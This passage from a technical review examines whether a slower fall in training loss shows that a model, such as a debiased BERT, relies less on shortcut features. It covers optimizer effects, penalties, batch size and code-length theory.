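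Real training uses larger steps, but the argument often holds for the first part of training. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) compares learning rates of 0.01 and 0.02 on one network. Both runs initially follow the same path, with the 0.02 run moving twice as fast. Each run leaves that path when the sharpness, which is the loss's curvature in the direction where it curves most, reaches 2 divided by the run's learning rate. Beyond that point, the steps overshoot. Many of the networks in the paper behaved this way, though not all.

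If runs with different learning rates differ only in speed, their loss curves overlap when plotted against the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. In *Edge Flow* (2026), the curves overlap in this way during the initial descent. They separate once each run reaches its limit of stability, which happens earlier for larger rates. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) distinguishes two effects of the learning rate. The rate sets how fast the weights move along their path, and it also changes the path by determining how sharp a region the weights can stay in.

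### Adam and unequal example weights

Researchers usually fine-tune BERT with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Adam keeps a running average *m* of a weight's recent gradients and a running average *v* of their squares. Leaving out a correction for the first steps, it changes the weight by

−η*m* / (√*v* + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the loss is ten times smaller, *m* and √*v* both shrink to a tenth and the ratio stays the same, apart from ε. A constant factor in the loss therefore hardly slows an Adam run, while a smaller learning rate still does.

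The choice of optimizer can change which feature a network uses. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), a small network was trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and twos, with a red patch in the corner of every zero and a green patch on the rest. After training with ordinary gradient descent on random batches, it got 66.6% right on test images with the colours swapped. After training with Adam, it relied more on the digits and did better. One possible reason is that, in the two-weight model, ordinary gradient descent initially raises the shortcut weight 2.4 times as fast as the core weight, while Adam's first step changes both by the same amount.

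Adam doesn't cancel the effect of weighting examples differently, because this changes the gradient's direction as well as its size. Suppose that in the two-weight model we multiply the loss on each aligned example by 1/9 and leave the loss on each conflicting example unchanged, so that the two groups count equally. The shortcut weight then initially stays at zero, and the core weight grows at a rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5. The unweighted average loss initially falls at a rate of 0.05 instead of 1.69, about 34 times more slowly.

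Only part of this slowdown is related to the shortcut. The average weight is 0.2, which makes the loss fall five times more slowly, though Adam would remove most of that effect. The remaining factor of 6.76 comes from the change in the gradient's direction. Assigning the same weights to examples at random would keep the average at 0.2. In a large dataset, the gradient would then point in almost the same direction as it does without weights, and the loss would fall five times more slowly with no change in shortcut use.

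The loss curve also depends on which loss the researchers plot. In this example, a weighted average of the losses starts at 0.139 and the unweighted average starts at 0.693, even though the model is the same.

Down-weighting can also change a model's answers without removing the shortcut from its internal representations. *Learning from Others* (Igbaria and Belinkov, 2024) cites earlier findings that models trained this way did better on data from a different source while their internal representations became more biased. A probe for the shortcut could then suggest more reliance on it while a test of the model's answers suggests less, and a slow loss curve would not distinguish a change in the answers from a change in the representations.

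### Softer targets

Some methods replace the label with a softer target, such as a probability of 0.8 for the right label and 0.1 for each of the two others. The loss is then

loss = −0.8 ln *p*<sub>1</sub> − 0.1 ln *p*<sub>2</sub> − 0.1 ln *p*<sub>3</sub>

The loss cannot fall below 0.639, which it reaches when the model's probabilities match the target. A model that assigns a probability of 0.99 to the right label and splits the rest evenly has a loss of 1.068, almost as high as the 1.099 from guessing. The minimum loss is the same whether the model uses the shortcut or the core feature.

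Softening the labels also slows the initial fall in loss. When the model still gives each label a probability of one third, the softer target multiplies the gradient by 0.7. The first steps therefore move the model in the same direction as in standard training, but the softened loss falls only about half as fast (0.7² = 0.49). The runs diverge later, because training on an example stops raising the probability of its correct label once that probability reaches 0.8, and aligned examples usually get there first. This could weaken the shortcut, but the slow start isn't evidence that it does.

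The floor needn't be the same for every example. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, in *Mind the Trade-off*, wanted to reduce shortcut use without losing accuracy on ordinary examples. They take the output of an ordinary trained model as the target and soften it more when a shortcut-based model gives the right label a higher probability *p*<sub>b</sub>. To do so, they raise each of the ordinary model's probabilities to the power 1 − *p*<sub>b</sub> and rescale them to add up to 1. If the ordinary model gives the three labels 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the targets are:

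| *p*<sub>b</sub> | Target for the right label | Target for each other label | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 1.07 |

On an example that the shortcut solves easily, the loss can hardly fall below 1.099, which is the loss from guessing. If nine out of ten examples are like this, the average loss can't go below 0.98. The plotted loss would look as if the model had learned almost nothing, even if it classified every example correctly. Cross-entropy with the original labels would show its progress much better, though the model's lower confidence would still raise that loss.

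### Penalties and masked words

A penalty can raise the plotted loss directly. In DBR, the total is

total loss = cross-entropy on the original + λ × JS(*P*, *Q*)

where JS is the divergence between the outputs on the original and masked versions. Zihao Li and colleagues set λ to 1.5 or 3.

If a model with two labels gives the right one a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.5 on the masked version, its cross-entropy is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.102. The total is then 0.26 with the smaller λ and 0.41 with the larger one. A curve of this total would be well above the loss curve of an ordinary BERT that gives the same probabilities.

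The penalty also changes what the model learns. An untrained classifier gives similar outputs on both versions, so the penalty starts small and has little influence. It grows as the model begins to use the masked words. If the masked version contains no clue to the label and the model's output on it stays at 0.5, the total loss with λ = 1.5 has a minimum of about 0.26, reached when the model gives the right label a probability of about 0.91 on the original. With λ = 3, the minimum is about 0.37, at a probability of about 0.81. A higher probability would raise the penalty by more than it lowered the cross-entropy.

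This limit is useful if the masked words are shortcuts, but it applies equally to words the model needs for the task. Zihao Li and colleagues acknowledge that masking can remove real content. With the premise "A man is asleep on a bench" and the hypothesis "The man is awake", a reader can't judge the hypothesis once "awake" is hidden. Penalizing the model for relying on that word discourages it from using the core feature. The loss would still fall more slowly, and the model could end up relying more on another cue that the masking left in place.

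Masking has a stronger effect on the loss curve in methods that compute the cross-entropy on the masked text. If masking removes content needed to predict the label from 10% of the examples in a task with three equally common labels, the lowest possible loss on those examples is 1.099 unless the model memorizes them. The average loss over all examples then can't fall below 0.11. DBR computes its cross-entropy on the original text, so masking can affect its curve only through the penalty.

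Other penalties can keep the loss higher without targeting a suspected feature. A penalty on large weights, for example, does this by limiting the model's confidence. One common kind, L1 regularization, can even make a model rely on a single input.

### Dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each training step and usually scales up the rest to compensate. The training loss is therefore measured on a partial network, and it tends to be higher than the loss of the full network.

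A simple version of dropout in the two-weight model switches off each input half of the time and doubles it otherwise. With the weights that standard training reaches at time 2, the average loss is 0.24 without dropout and 0.41 with it, although the model relies on the shortcut equally in both cases. If one run uses more dropout than another, part of the gap between their loss curves may therefore come from recording the loss with dropout on.

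Dropout can change the weights over longer training, which may increase or decrease reliance on shortcuts. But in the two-weight model, the average first step is the same with and without dropout, because doubling the remaining inputs makes up for the dropped ones.

Dropout also affects penalties like DBR's. It switches off different parts of the network on each pass, so even the same text gives slightly different outputs. Part of the divergence between the original and masked versions can therefore come from dropout rather than from the hidden words.

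### Batch size and the DBR curves

The batch size affects both the noise in each step and the number of steps in an epoch. DBR used batches of 18 for the debiased model and 32 for the identification model, which is the ordinary BERT that picks out the suspected words. MNLI has 392,702 training examples, so an epoch takes about 21,800 steps for the debiased model and 12,300 for the identification model.

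Zihao Li and colleagues do not say in the text whether the horizontal axis of their plot counts steps or examples. After 5,000 steps, the identification model has seen 160,000 examples, or 41% of the training set, while the debiased model has seen 90,000, or 23%. If the axis counts steps, the debiased model has always seen less data at the same point on the plot, which could help to explain why its loss falls more slowly.

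If the loss is plotted against the fraction of the epoch completed, the debiased model has taken 1.78 times as many steps at every point. With the same learning rate, its loss should normally fall faster. A slower curve would then be harder to attribute to the batch size and would fit the paper's explanation better. However, the smaller batches also make the gradient noisier, by a factor of √(32/18) ≈ 1.33, which offsets part of the benefit of the extra steps.

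These figures matter only if the standard curve shows the identification model, which is also unclear from the text. If the curve comes from a separate baseline trained with batches of 18, there is no difference in batch size.

Zihao Li and colleagues also don't say whether the plotted loss includes the penalty. If it does, at least part of the gap comes from adding the penalty to the debiased model's loss. If it doesn't, the debiased model did give the right labels lower probabilities during the first epoch, but the penalty could cause this by limiting the model's confidence, whichever words the method masked. Their reading of the curve may be right, but they would need a plot of cross-entropy alone, against the number of examples seen, to establish even that the debiased model learned to fit the labels more slowly.

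### Larger learning rates with less shortcut reliance

The explanations so far slow the fall in loss without necessarily changing how much a model relies on shortcuts, but experiments with the learning rate suggest that slower training can increase that reliance. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on data with known shortcuts and varied the learning rate. They generally kept the rate constant during training, used no other regularization and stopped when the network classified every training example correctly. They excluded rates at which training broke down and averaged at least three runs for each setting.

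They tested the networks on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. In Colored MNIST, the task is to recognise a digit whose colour is the shortcut. In Double MNIST, there are two digits, and the brighter one is the shortcut for the other. In both, 2.5% of the training images conflicted with the shortcut. MNIST-CIFAR combines a digit with a photograph, and 10% of its training images conflicted. These are the lowest and highest accuracies that Barsbey and colleagues found across the learning rates:

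| Dataset | Network | Learning rates | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001–0.5 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet50 | 0.001–0.1 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet50 | 0.001–0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |

Barsbey and colleagues found that higher learning rates led to less reliance on the shortcut across datasets and networks. The learning rate must have changed more than the pace of training, because otherwise all the runs would have followed the same path to the same stopping point. Too little training at the low rates doesn't explain the difference either, since test accuracy changed very little when they continued until the training loss was below 0.00001.

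A higher learning rate normally lowers the loss in fewer steps, as long as training stays stable. The runs that relied least on shortcuts were therefore probably among the faster ones. Someone who lowered the learning rate and took the slower curve as a sign of less shortcut use would probably be wrong.

The effect was smaller in a setting closer to BERT fine-tuning. Barsbey and colleagues took a transformer pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned it on pictures of celebrities, using a variant of Adam. Accuracy on the worst-scoring group ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% across learning rates from 0.0000001 to 0.0001. So it is unclear how much a moderate change in the learning rate would matter for a language model like those in the DBR experiment.

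### How large steps could weaken a shortcut

Barsbey and colleagues propose that confident errors on conflicting examples are the cause. Networks learn the shortcut early at any learning rate. With a high rate, the weights and outputs then grow quickly, so the network assigns very high probability to its answers, including the wrong ones. Under cross-entropy, the conflicting examples then dominate the gradient.

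Suppose that 2.5% of a batch conflicts with the shortcut and that the margin is *k* on every aligned example and −*k* on every conflicting one:

| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on an aligned example | 0.313 | 0.007 |
| Loss on a conflicting example | 1.313 | 5.007 |
| Conflicting examples' share of the batch loss | 10% | 95% |
| Conflicting examples' share of the total pull on the outputs | 7% | 79% |

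Scaling up a network's outputs acts much like giving more weight to conflicting examples, even when no one has identified which examples those are. Barsbey and colleagues prove that when outputs are scaled by *k*, the ratio of the loss on conflicting examples to the loss on aligned ones grows roughly like *k*e<sup>α*k*</sup>, where α is the margin on aligned examples before scaling. They argue that the resulting large updates break up the parts of the network that depend on the shortcut. With a small learning rate, the network can keep those parts and memorize the conflicting examples.

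Their experiments fit this account. In ResNet18, accuracy on the unbiased test data correlated very strongly with the peak share of a batch's loss that came from conflicting examples during training. On Colored MNIST with a learning rate of 0.1, maps of which pixels influenced the output showed an early focus on the shortcut that later faded. The evidence is still correlational, and they describe their work as far from a complete explanation.

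The mechanism resembles the saturation that Chou and Hoang describe, in which aligned examples lose their influence once the model has fitted them. If either account is right, a fast initial fall in loss could be a step towards the model relying less on the shortcut.

A large gap between the losses on aligned and conflicting examples isn't a reliable sign of shortcut use either. Puli and colleagues had suggested that large learning rates help by narrowing this gap, but Barsbey and colleagues found that they widened it on two datasets. On Double MNIST, the average loss on conflicting examples was about 105 times the loss on aligned ones at a low learning rate and about 135,000 times at a high one, yet the models trained at the high rate relied less on the shortcut.

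The first part of training seems to matter most. In one experiment, ResNet18 started training on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.1, which was lowered to 0.001 after different numbers of steps. About 1,000 steps at the high rate were enough to gain almost its full benefit. With batches of 100, that is two passes through the 50,000 training images. This supports the idea that early training can have lasting effects, but here the beneficial early phase used a high learning rate.

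### Noise from random batches

Batch size and momentum can change a model's reliance on shortcuts as much as a high learning rate does. For ResNet18 on Colored MNIST, Barsbey and colleagues obtained accuracies from 68.4% to 90.3% by changing the batch size, and from 68.4% to 91.2% by changing the momentum (how much of each step carries over into the next). DBR's smaller batches might therefore affect its scores on conflicting tests as well as its loss curve, although the two batch sizes, 18 and 32, are not far apart.

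Li and colleagues offer a theory of how noise from random batches could favour the core feature. They treat every training example as a player in a game. Each player's strategy is to push the network's updates towards either a part that computes the core feature or a part that computes the shortcut. A player's payoff is how much the loss on that example falls after an update. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common, and players occasionally switch strategies at random.

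Let *w*<sub>c</sub> and *w*<sub>s</sub> be how far training has already developed the core and shortcut parts, and γ how much the two strategies interfere. The payoffs are:

| Player's strategy | Update favours the core part | Update favours the shortcut part |
|---|---|---|
| Core | *A* | −γ*A* |
| Shortcut | γ*B* | *B* |

where *A* = 1 + γ*w*<sub>s</sub> − *w*<sub>c</sub> and *B* = 1 − *w*<sub>s</sub> − γ*w*<sub>c</sub>.

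Suppose the network has learned the shortcut first, with *w*<sub>s</sub> = 0.4, *w*<sub>c</sub> = 0.02 and γ = 0.5. Then *A* is 1.18 and *B* is 0.59, so each player would gain twice as much if they all chose the core. But a player who chooses it alone loses 0.59, because the others push the network the wrong way. A player gains more from the core strategy only when more than 57% of the players follow it.

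Li and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the shortcut wins in the long run when every update uses the whole training set, so that all players face the same average mix. Random batches vary in their mix, so some favour the core strategy even when most players follow the shortcut, and with enough examples the core strategy wins instead.

The proofs rest on the strong assumptions that the two parts of the network already exist and are separate, that the two strategies are at right angles and equally strong, and that the loss is squared error. Li and colleagues also treat the division of players into batches as an approximation to real batches. The theory shows that batch noise could change which feature prevails, but it can't predict the effect of reducing BERT's batch size from 32 to 18.

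They also compared full-batch training with batches of 128 on a two-class version of Colored MNIST. Both networks reached 100% training accuracy and a training loss of about zero. The examples' gradients still separated mainly by colour after full-batch training, but by digit class after training with batches of 128. Accuracy on ordinary test data differed only slightly, at 97.10% for full-batch training and 98.06% for batches of 128. The gradients are more relevant here because the test images contain the same link between colour and label as the training set.

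Noise in the updates reduced the networks' shortcut bias, but adding random noise to the images increased it, even though that noise carried no information about the label. Noisy images are also usually harder to fit, so a noisier dataset could produce both a slower fall in loss and a model that relies more on the shortcut.

### Convergence as the geometry of features

A debiasing paper may also report better convergence without saying anything about the speed of the loss. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, use the term for neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training on balanced data. They measure three aspects of it:

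- whether the network's final features for examples of the same class gather around one point
- whether the classes are spread out as evenly as possible
- whether the classifier's weights line up with the centres of the classes

All three measures approach zero when the pattern is complete. In standard training on photographs where a type of corruption served as the shortcut, they fell quickly while accuracy on aligned examples rose, but levelled off after about 60 of the 500 epochs. The standard model still converged in the usual sense, since its loss on conflicting training examples went to zero, but its accuracy on conflicting test examples stayed low.

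Wang and colleagues' debiased model came much closer to the full pattern. With 5% conflicting examples, debiasing also raised test accuracy from 39.5% to 65.3%. Their method gives the classifier a fixed vector for each image that identifies its corruption, so learning the shortcut from the pixels lowers the training loss less. For testing, they replace the vector with zeros.

This method might make the training loss fall faster, because it gives the model the shortcut directly. Giving the two-weight model a second copy of the shortcut input steepens the initial slope of the loss from −1.69 to −3.13. Both copies get equal weights, so removing the added one for testing halves the shortcut's influence. The remaining model relies on the shortcut less than one trained for the same time without the copy, even though its training loss fell faster at the start.

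## What the area under a loss curve measures

If a model predicts every example before training on it, the area under its loss curve is exactly the length of a message that would convey all the labels to someone who has only the inputs. This is the best theoretical support for the argument that a slower fall in loss means less reliance on shortcuts, because the start of the message is longer when the model can't use an easy cue early on. But other theoretical results link fast training to good generalization, which seems to point the other way.

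### Losses as message lengths

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, explain the idea with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. If they share a model that gives a label the probability *p*, an efficient code for that label needs

bits = −log<sub>2</sub> *p*

This is the cross-entropy loss with a different logarithm, so a loss of 0.693, from guessing between two labels, is 1 bit.

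Prequential coding lets Alice and Bob use a model that learns as they go:

1. They start with identical untrained networks and agree on the training procedure, including its random choices.
2. Alice encodes the first label using her network's prediction.
3. Bob decodes the label, and both train on that example, so their networks stay identical.
4. They continue in the same way with the next label.

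Bob ends up with all the labels and the trained network, although Alice never sends any weights. The total length of the message is the sum of the losses, which is the area under the curve of loss against number of examples.

In practice, Blier and Ollivier retrained the network only at certain points and sent the labels between those points as a block. The labels of 60,000 handwritten digits took 199,000 bits to send by guessing and 4,100 bits with their best network. For 50,000 small photographs, the figures were 166,000 and 45,300.

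The area can be large even when the features aren't hard to learn, because large networks can overfit the first few examples and then predict the next ones worse than guessing would. On the photographs, one network's loss per label fell below that of guessing after 1,000 examples, but its early predictions were so poor that its total loss stayed above that of guessing until 5,000 examples.

### Repeated examples

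Ordinary training computes the loss on each batch before using that batch to update the weights. As *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes, the losses in the first epoch therefore effectively estimate the loss on new data. From the second epoch on, they no longer do, because the network has already trained on the same examples and a low loss may only mean that it has memorized the labels. Bob also has those labels by then, so predicting them again gives him no new information.

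Blier and Ollivier prove that hardly any set of random labels has a short code. For 1,000 random binary labels, the chance that any method could send them in fewer than 989 bits is at most 1 in 1,024. Yet a large network can fit random labels perfectly if it sees them often enough. If one network memorizes them in 5 epochs and another in 50, the areas under their full loss curves differ greatly, but sending the labels takes about 1,000 bits or more with either network.

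A learner may still go over old examples many times, as long as only its first prediction of each label counts towards the total.

The DBR curves cover only the first epoch, so they avoid the problem of repeated examples. But DBR chooses which words to mask using a BERT that has already trained on all the labels, so Bob couldn't reproduce the debiased run without already having the labels. The area under the debiased curve is therefore not strictly a code length, even if the plotted loss leaves out the penalty.

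### A shortcut learned in 20 examples

Suppose there are two equally common labels and a shortcut that is right 90% of the time. A learner guesses for 20 examples, at 1 bit each, and then uses the shortcut with a confidence of 0.9. Each further label costs 0.469 bits on average, which is the familiar loss of 0.325 converted to bits. A second learner can use only the core feature. It guesses for 600 examples and then predicts every label with certainty, at no cost. A third uses the shortcut from example 20 and the core feature from example 600. Their total costs in bits are:

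| Examples | Shortcut only | Core only | Shortcut, then core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 58 | 100 | 58 |
| 600 | 292 | 600 | 292 |
| 1,000 | 480 | 600 | 292 |
| 1,257 | 600 | 600 | 292 |
| 5,000 | 2,356 | 600 | 292 |

The shortcut gives a shorter code than the core feature until about 1,257 examples, where 20 + 0.469 × (*n* − 20) reaches 600. Below that number, a learner that minimizes code length should choose the shortcut, even though it is wrong 10% of the time.

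The last two columns compare a learner that can use the shortcut with one that can't. The learner without the shortcut accumulates 308 more bits of loss, all within the first 600 examples. Until it finds the core feature, it has nothing to predict the labels with, so its loss stays high. If the shortcut is the only cue that is quick to learn, a debiasing method that blocks it must slow the initial fall in loss.

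A slow early fall in loss doesn't show that a model has avoided the shortcut. A learner that takes 600 examples to find the shortcut has a loss of 1 bit per label until then, so its early curve is identical to that of the core learner. The later part of the curve is more informative, because the shortcut learner's loss falls to 0.469 bits while the core learner's falls to zero. If a model's average loss on examples it has never seen is reliably below 0.469 bits, it must be using something other than memorization and this shortcut, though it may still be using the shortcut too.

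The total area can also be smaller for the learner without the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut delays learning of the core feature, as Qiu and colleagues found, and the third learner switches at example 2,000 instead of 600. Its total then rises to 949 bits, compared with 600 bits for the learner that never had the shortcut.

### Predicting when networks switch features

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether real networks switch features where code lengths predict. They split the total into the cost of the rule itself and the cost of the labels once the learner knows the rule:

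total = cost of rule + *N* × cost per label

where *N* is the number of examples. They estimate the cost of a rule by the area between the loss curve and its final level. In the example above, this is 20 × (1 − 0.469) = 10.6 bits for the shortcut and 600 bits for the core feature, which gives the same crossover at about 1,257 examples.

The task was to decide whether a coloured handwritten digit was 5 or higher. In one setting, the colour indicated the right answer 75% of the time. Marty and colleagues measured the complexity of the colour rule on data where only colour was informative, and of the digit rule on data where only the digit was. They then trained small networks on datasets of different sizes and shuffled the colours or the digits across the test images to see which the networks relied on.

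The networks relied on colour when they had little training data and switched to the digit as they had more. The switch was gradual, occurred around the predicted dataset size, and needed less data when the colour was less reliable. Across all settings, including those of a second experiment, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

In the second experiment, the shortcut was harder to learn than the digit. The digit now gave the right label only 85% of the time. A pattern of pixels at the edge of the image showed which of two colour codes applied, so pattern and colour together gave the label perfectly. A network had to memorize up to 100 patterns per code to use this cue. Networks relied on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes but switched to the patterns when they had enough data. A network can therefore also learn slowly because it is learning a complicated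 shortcut.

These results concern the size of the dataset, not the stage of a single run. Marty and colleagues trained a new network for each dataset size until it stopped improving. They used simple networks and images because the method needs many training runs.

### Fast training as a sign of good generalization

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) gives the best-known argument for treating fast training as a sign of good generalization. The argument starts from stability. A training method is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the trained model's loss on any example. Such a method can't depend much on any single example, so the model's average loss on new data must be close to its training loss.

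They compare two runs of gradient descent on training sets that differ in one of *n* examples. The runs can begin to diverge only when they reach that example, and each step has just a 1 in *n* chance of picking it. If the loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl, the expected gap between training loss and loss on new data is at most

gap ≤ (2*L*²/*n*) × (sum of the learning rates over all steps)

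where *L* is the largest possible gradient. With *L* = 1, 10,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 0.02 after 10,000 steps and 0.2 after 100,000. The proof also assumes that the gradient changes smoothly and that the learning rate isn't too large.

For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, Hardt and colleagues prove a weaker limit, which requires losses between 0 and 1 and a learning rate that shrinks at least as fast as *c*/*t*, where *c* is a constant and *t* is the step. Fine-tuning BERT with Adam and cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, doesn't meet these conditions.

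"Fast" here means few steps. Two runs with the same number of steps, learning rates, *L* and *n* get the same limit, even if the loss falls faster in one than in the other. The theorem therefore can't be used to choose between a standard and a debiased run based on the shape of their loss curves in the first epoch.

Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, use a definition of speed that is closer to code length. Their starting point is the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the data before seeing any of it, averaged over all the weights it might have. One can break this probability down example by example:

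log P(data) = Σ log P(example *i* | examples 1 to *i* − 1)

If a learner updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, its prequential code length is the negative base-2 logarithm of its marginal likelihood. A model that needs few examples to predict well has a high marginal likelihood, which statisticians often use to choose between models.

Lyle and colleagues prove that gradient descent can estimate a lower bound on this quantity for linear models and infinitely wide networks when the model is trained with a regression loss and retrained as examples are added. For ordinary networks, they offer only preliminary evidence. Among small networks trained on pictures of clothing, those with a lower sum of training losses also had a lower loss on test data.

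Even for the models covered by the theory, this kind of speed differs from the number of steps to convergence. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) points out that a model can converge later and still have the higher marginal likelihood if it predicts better at the start. For example, suppose one learner has a loss of 0.3 bits per label for 1,000 examples, another has a loss of 1 bit per label for 600 examples, and both have zero loss afterwards. The second finishes learning sooner, but its total loss is 600 bits, compared with 300 for the first. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) adds that the marginal likelihood can favour a model that generalizes poorly, because it also penalizes bad predictions made before the model has seen much data.

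### New data with the same shortcut

Both theories concern new data from the same source as the training data, where the shortcut still works. The shortcut-only learner generalizes perfectly in this sense, since it pays 0.469 bits per label on old and new examples alike. The cost changes only when the shortcut becomes less reliable:

| Examples where the shortcut is right | Cost per label, shortcut only | Cost per label, core only |
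|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.469 bits | 0 bits |
| 50% | 1.74 bits | 0 bits |
| 10% | 3.01 bits | 0 bits |

After 600 examples, the marginal likelihood would be 2<sup>308</sup> times as high for the shortcut-only learner as for the core learner. That ratio is a reasonable measure of how well each has predicted the data so far, but not of how well each would predict data on which the shortcut fails. Lyle and colleagues say that their work does not consider such data, and warn that better generalization from a biased training set can perpetuate the bias.

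A more recent result has the same limit. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) subtracted the final training loss from the prequential code length and compared the result with the gap between training and test performance. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was about 0.92, so networks with more area above their final training loss tended to have larger gaps. But the test images came from the same source as the training images. On this measure, the shortcut-only learner scores about 11 bits and the core learner 600, so the shortcut looks safer.

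A slow curve can therefore mean that a model generalizes badly even to ordinary data, or that it lacks a shortcut that would have helped on ordinary data. Accuracy on ordinary test examples helps tell these apart. DBR with soft masking started more slowly than standard BERT but matched its final accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples.

### Easily extracted features in language models

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, used code length to predict which feature a language model would adopt. They trained a classifier to detect the shortcut and another to detect the core feature, and computed a prequential code length for each. A short code means that the feature is easy to extract. Their measure was the ratio

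relative extractability = code length of shortcut / code length of core feature

so a higher value means that the core feature is relatively easier to extract.

The first experiments used sequences of ten numbers, where the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, the two features had similar code lengths. A small network learned to ignore the shortcut in this case when only 0.1% of the training examples had the shortcut without the core feature. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, its code was about 1,000 times as long as the shortcut's, and the network kept relying on the shortcut even when a large share of the training examples contradicted it.

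Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned language models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the core feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each pair, they found the smallest share of conflicting examples the model needed to solve the task almost perfectly. The easier the core feature was to extract, the smaller this share was, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained model. In pairs where the core feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models learned the core feature even without conflicting examples.

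This supports the view that models prefer features they can learn quickly, but Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown that extractability is the cause. They also measured each feature with a classifier trained for that purpose. The loss curve of an ordinary run mixes all the features, so one can't calculate the ratio from it.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) later reported the same preference when GPT-2 models learn from rewards. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) noted that the idea doesn't carry over easily to models that learn a task from examples in their prompt. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used code length to show that a shortcut can become easier to extract from a model after debiasing.

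Code length may not explain every preference a model shows. A more recent paper, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), tested small language models on multiplication with a false rule that added an offset from a table. A longer table takes more bits to describe, so if code length drove the models' preference, they should have favored the correct answer more strongly as the table grew from 1 offset to 64. Their preference did rise when the researchers compared the correct answer with the one false answer in the training text. But a model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over many false answers, making each one less likely, which explains the rise without any preference for shorter rules.

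Researchers can also use code length to compare two rules within one trained model. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) describes labelling new examples according to each candidate rule and measuring which set of labels the learner can encode in fewer bits. On examples where the shortcut and the core feature predict different labels, this would show which of the two the model's predictions are closer to, however fast its training loss fell.

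## Tests that link learning speed to shortcut use

A direct test of the argument is to train many models and check whether how fast each one learned correlates with how much it relies on a shortcut. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) came close to this in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, using networks that take two inputs for each example, such as a colour video and a depth video of the same hand gesture. They suspected that such a network comes to rely on whichever input it learns from fastest.

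### Speed and reliance in networks with two inputs

Each input has its own branch of the network. Both branches predict the label, and connections between them let each one use information from the other. To cut off an input, Wu and colleagues replaced what a branch receives from the other one with its average over the training set. They then computed

conditional utilization = (accuracy with both inputs − accuracy with the other input cut off) / accuracy with both inputs

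In one gesture network, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without information from the depth video, but the depth branch lost only 1% without the colour video. The network therefore relied almost entirely on depth.

Their second measure, conditional learning speed, compares how strongly training changes different parts of the network. The size of an update to a group of weights is

update = (length of the gradient)² / (length of the weights)²

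For each branch, they summed the updates to the weights that bring in the other input, divided that by the same sum for the weights that process the branch's own input, and took the logarithm. The difference between the two branches' values shows which input the network learned from faster, and the difference between their utilization values shows which input it relies on more.

Wu and colleagues trained 80 networks on digits, 27 on three-dimensional objects and 60 on gestures, with various learning rates and random starting points. The average imbalance in utilization was about 0.3 for digits, 0.1 for objects and 0.4 for gestures. When networks received two copies of the same input, it was about zero. In each case, the imbalances in learning speed had a similar distribution to those in utilization, and they concluded that learning speed can stand in for utilization.

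Utilization imbalance and speed imbalance can have similar distributions across models without matching in each model. Suppose four networks have utilization imbalances of −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and speed imbalances of 0.2, −0.6, 0.6 and −0.2, respectively. Both lists contain the same four values, so their histograms are identical, but the correlation between them is zero. Wu and colleagues compare the histograms but don't report a correlation across individual models.

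A further experiment gives somewhat better evidence. It used ten strengths of L1 regularization, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, to train networks on front and rear views of objects. As more weights approached zero, the imbalances in learning speed and in utilization both grew. But the plots show each imbalance against the share of near-zero weights, not against each other, so the two might not correlate among networks trained with the same penalty strength.

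The same experiment gives some reason to doubt the argument from loss curves. A penalty on the weights usually keeps the training loss higher, yet a stronger penalty made the networks depend more on a single view. Wu and colleagues did not plot the loss, and neither view is a shortcut, so the result suggests only that constraining a model does not necessarily make it rely more evenly on the views.

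### Balancing the speeds

Wu and colleagues also intervened during training. Whenever the imbalance in speed passed a threshold, they took several steps with one branch cut off from the other input, which made it learn more from its own. For comparison, they chose at random between these balancing steps and ordinary ones. The digit task contained a real shortcut, because one of the two images was coloured and its colour strongly predicted the digit in training but not in testing. These are the test accuracies:

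| Training | Digits | Objects | Gestures |
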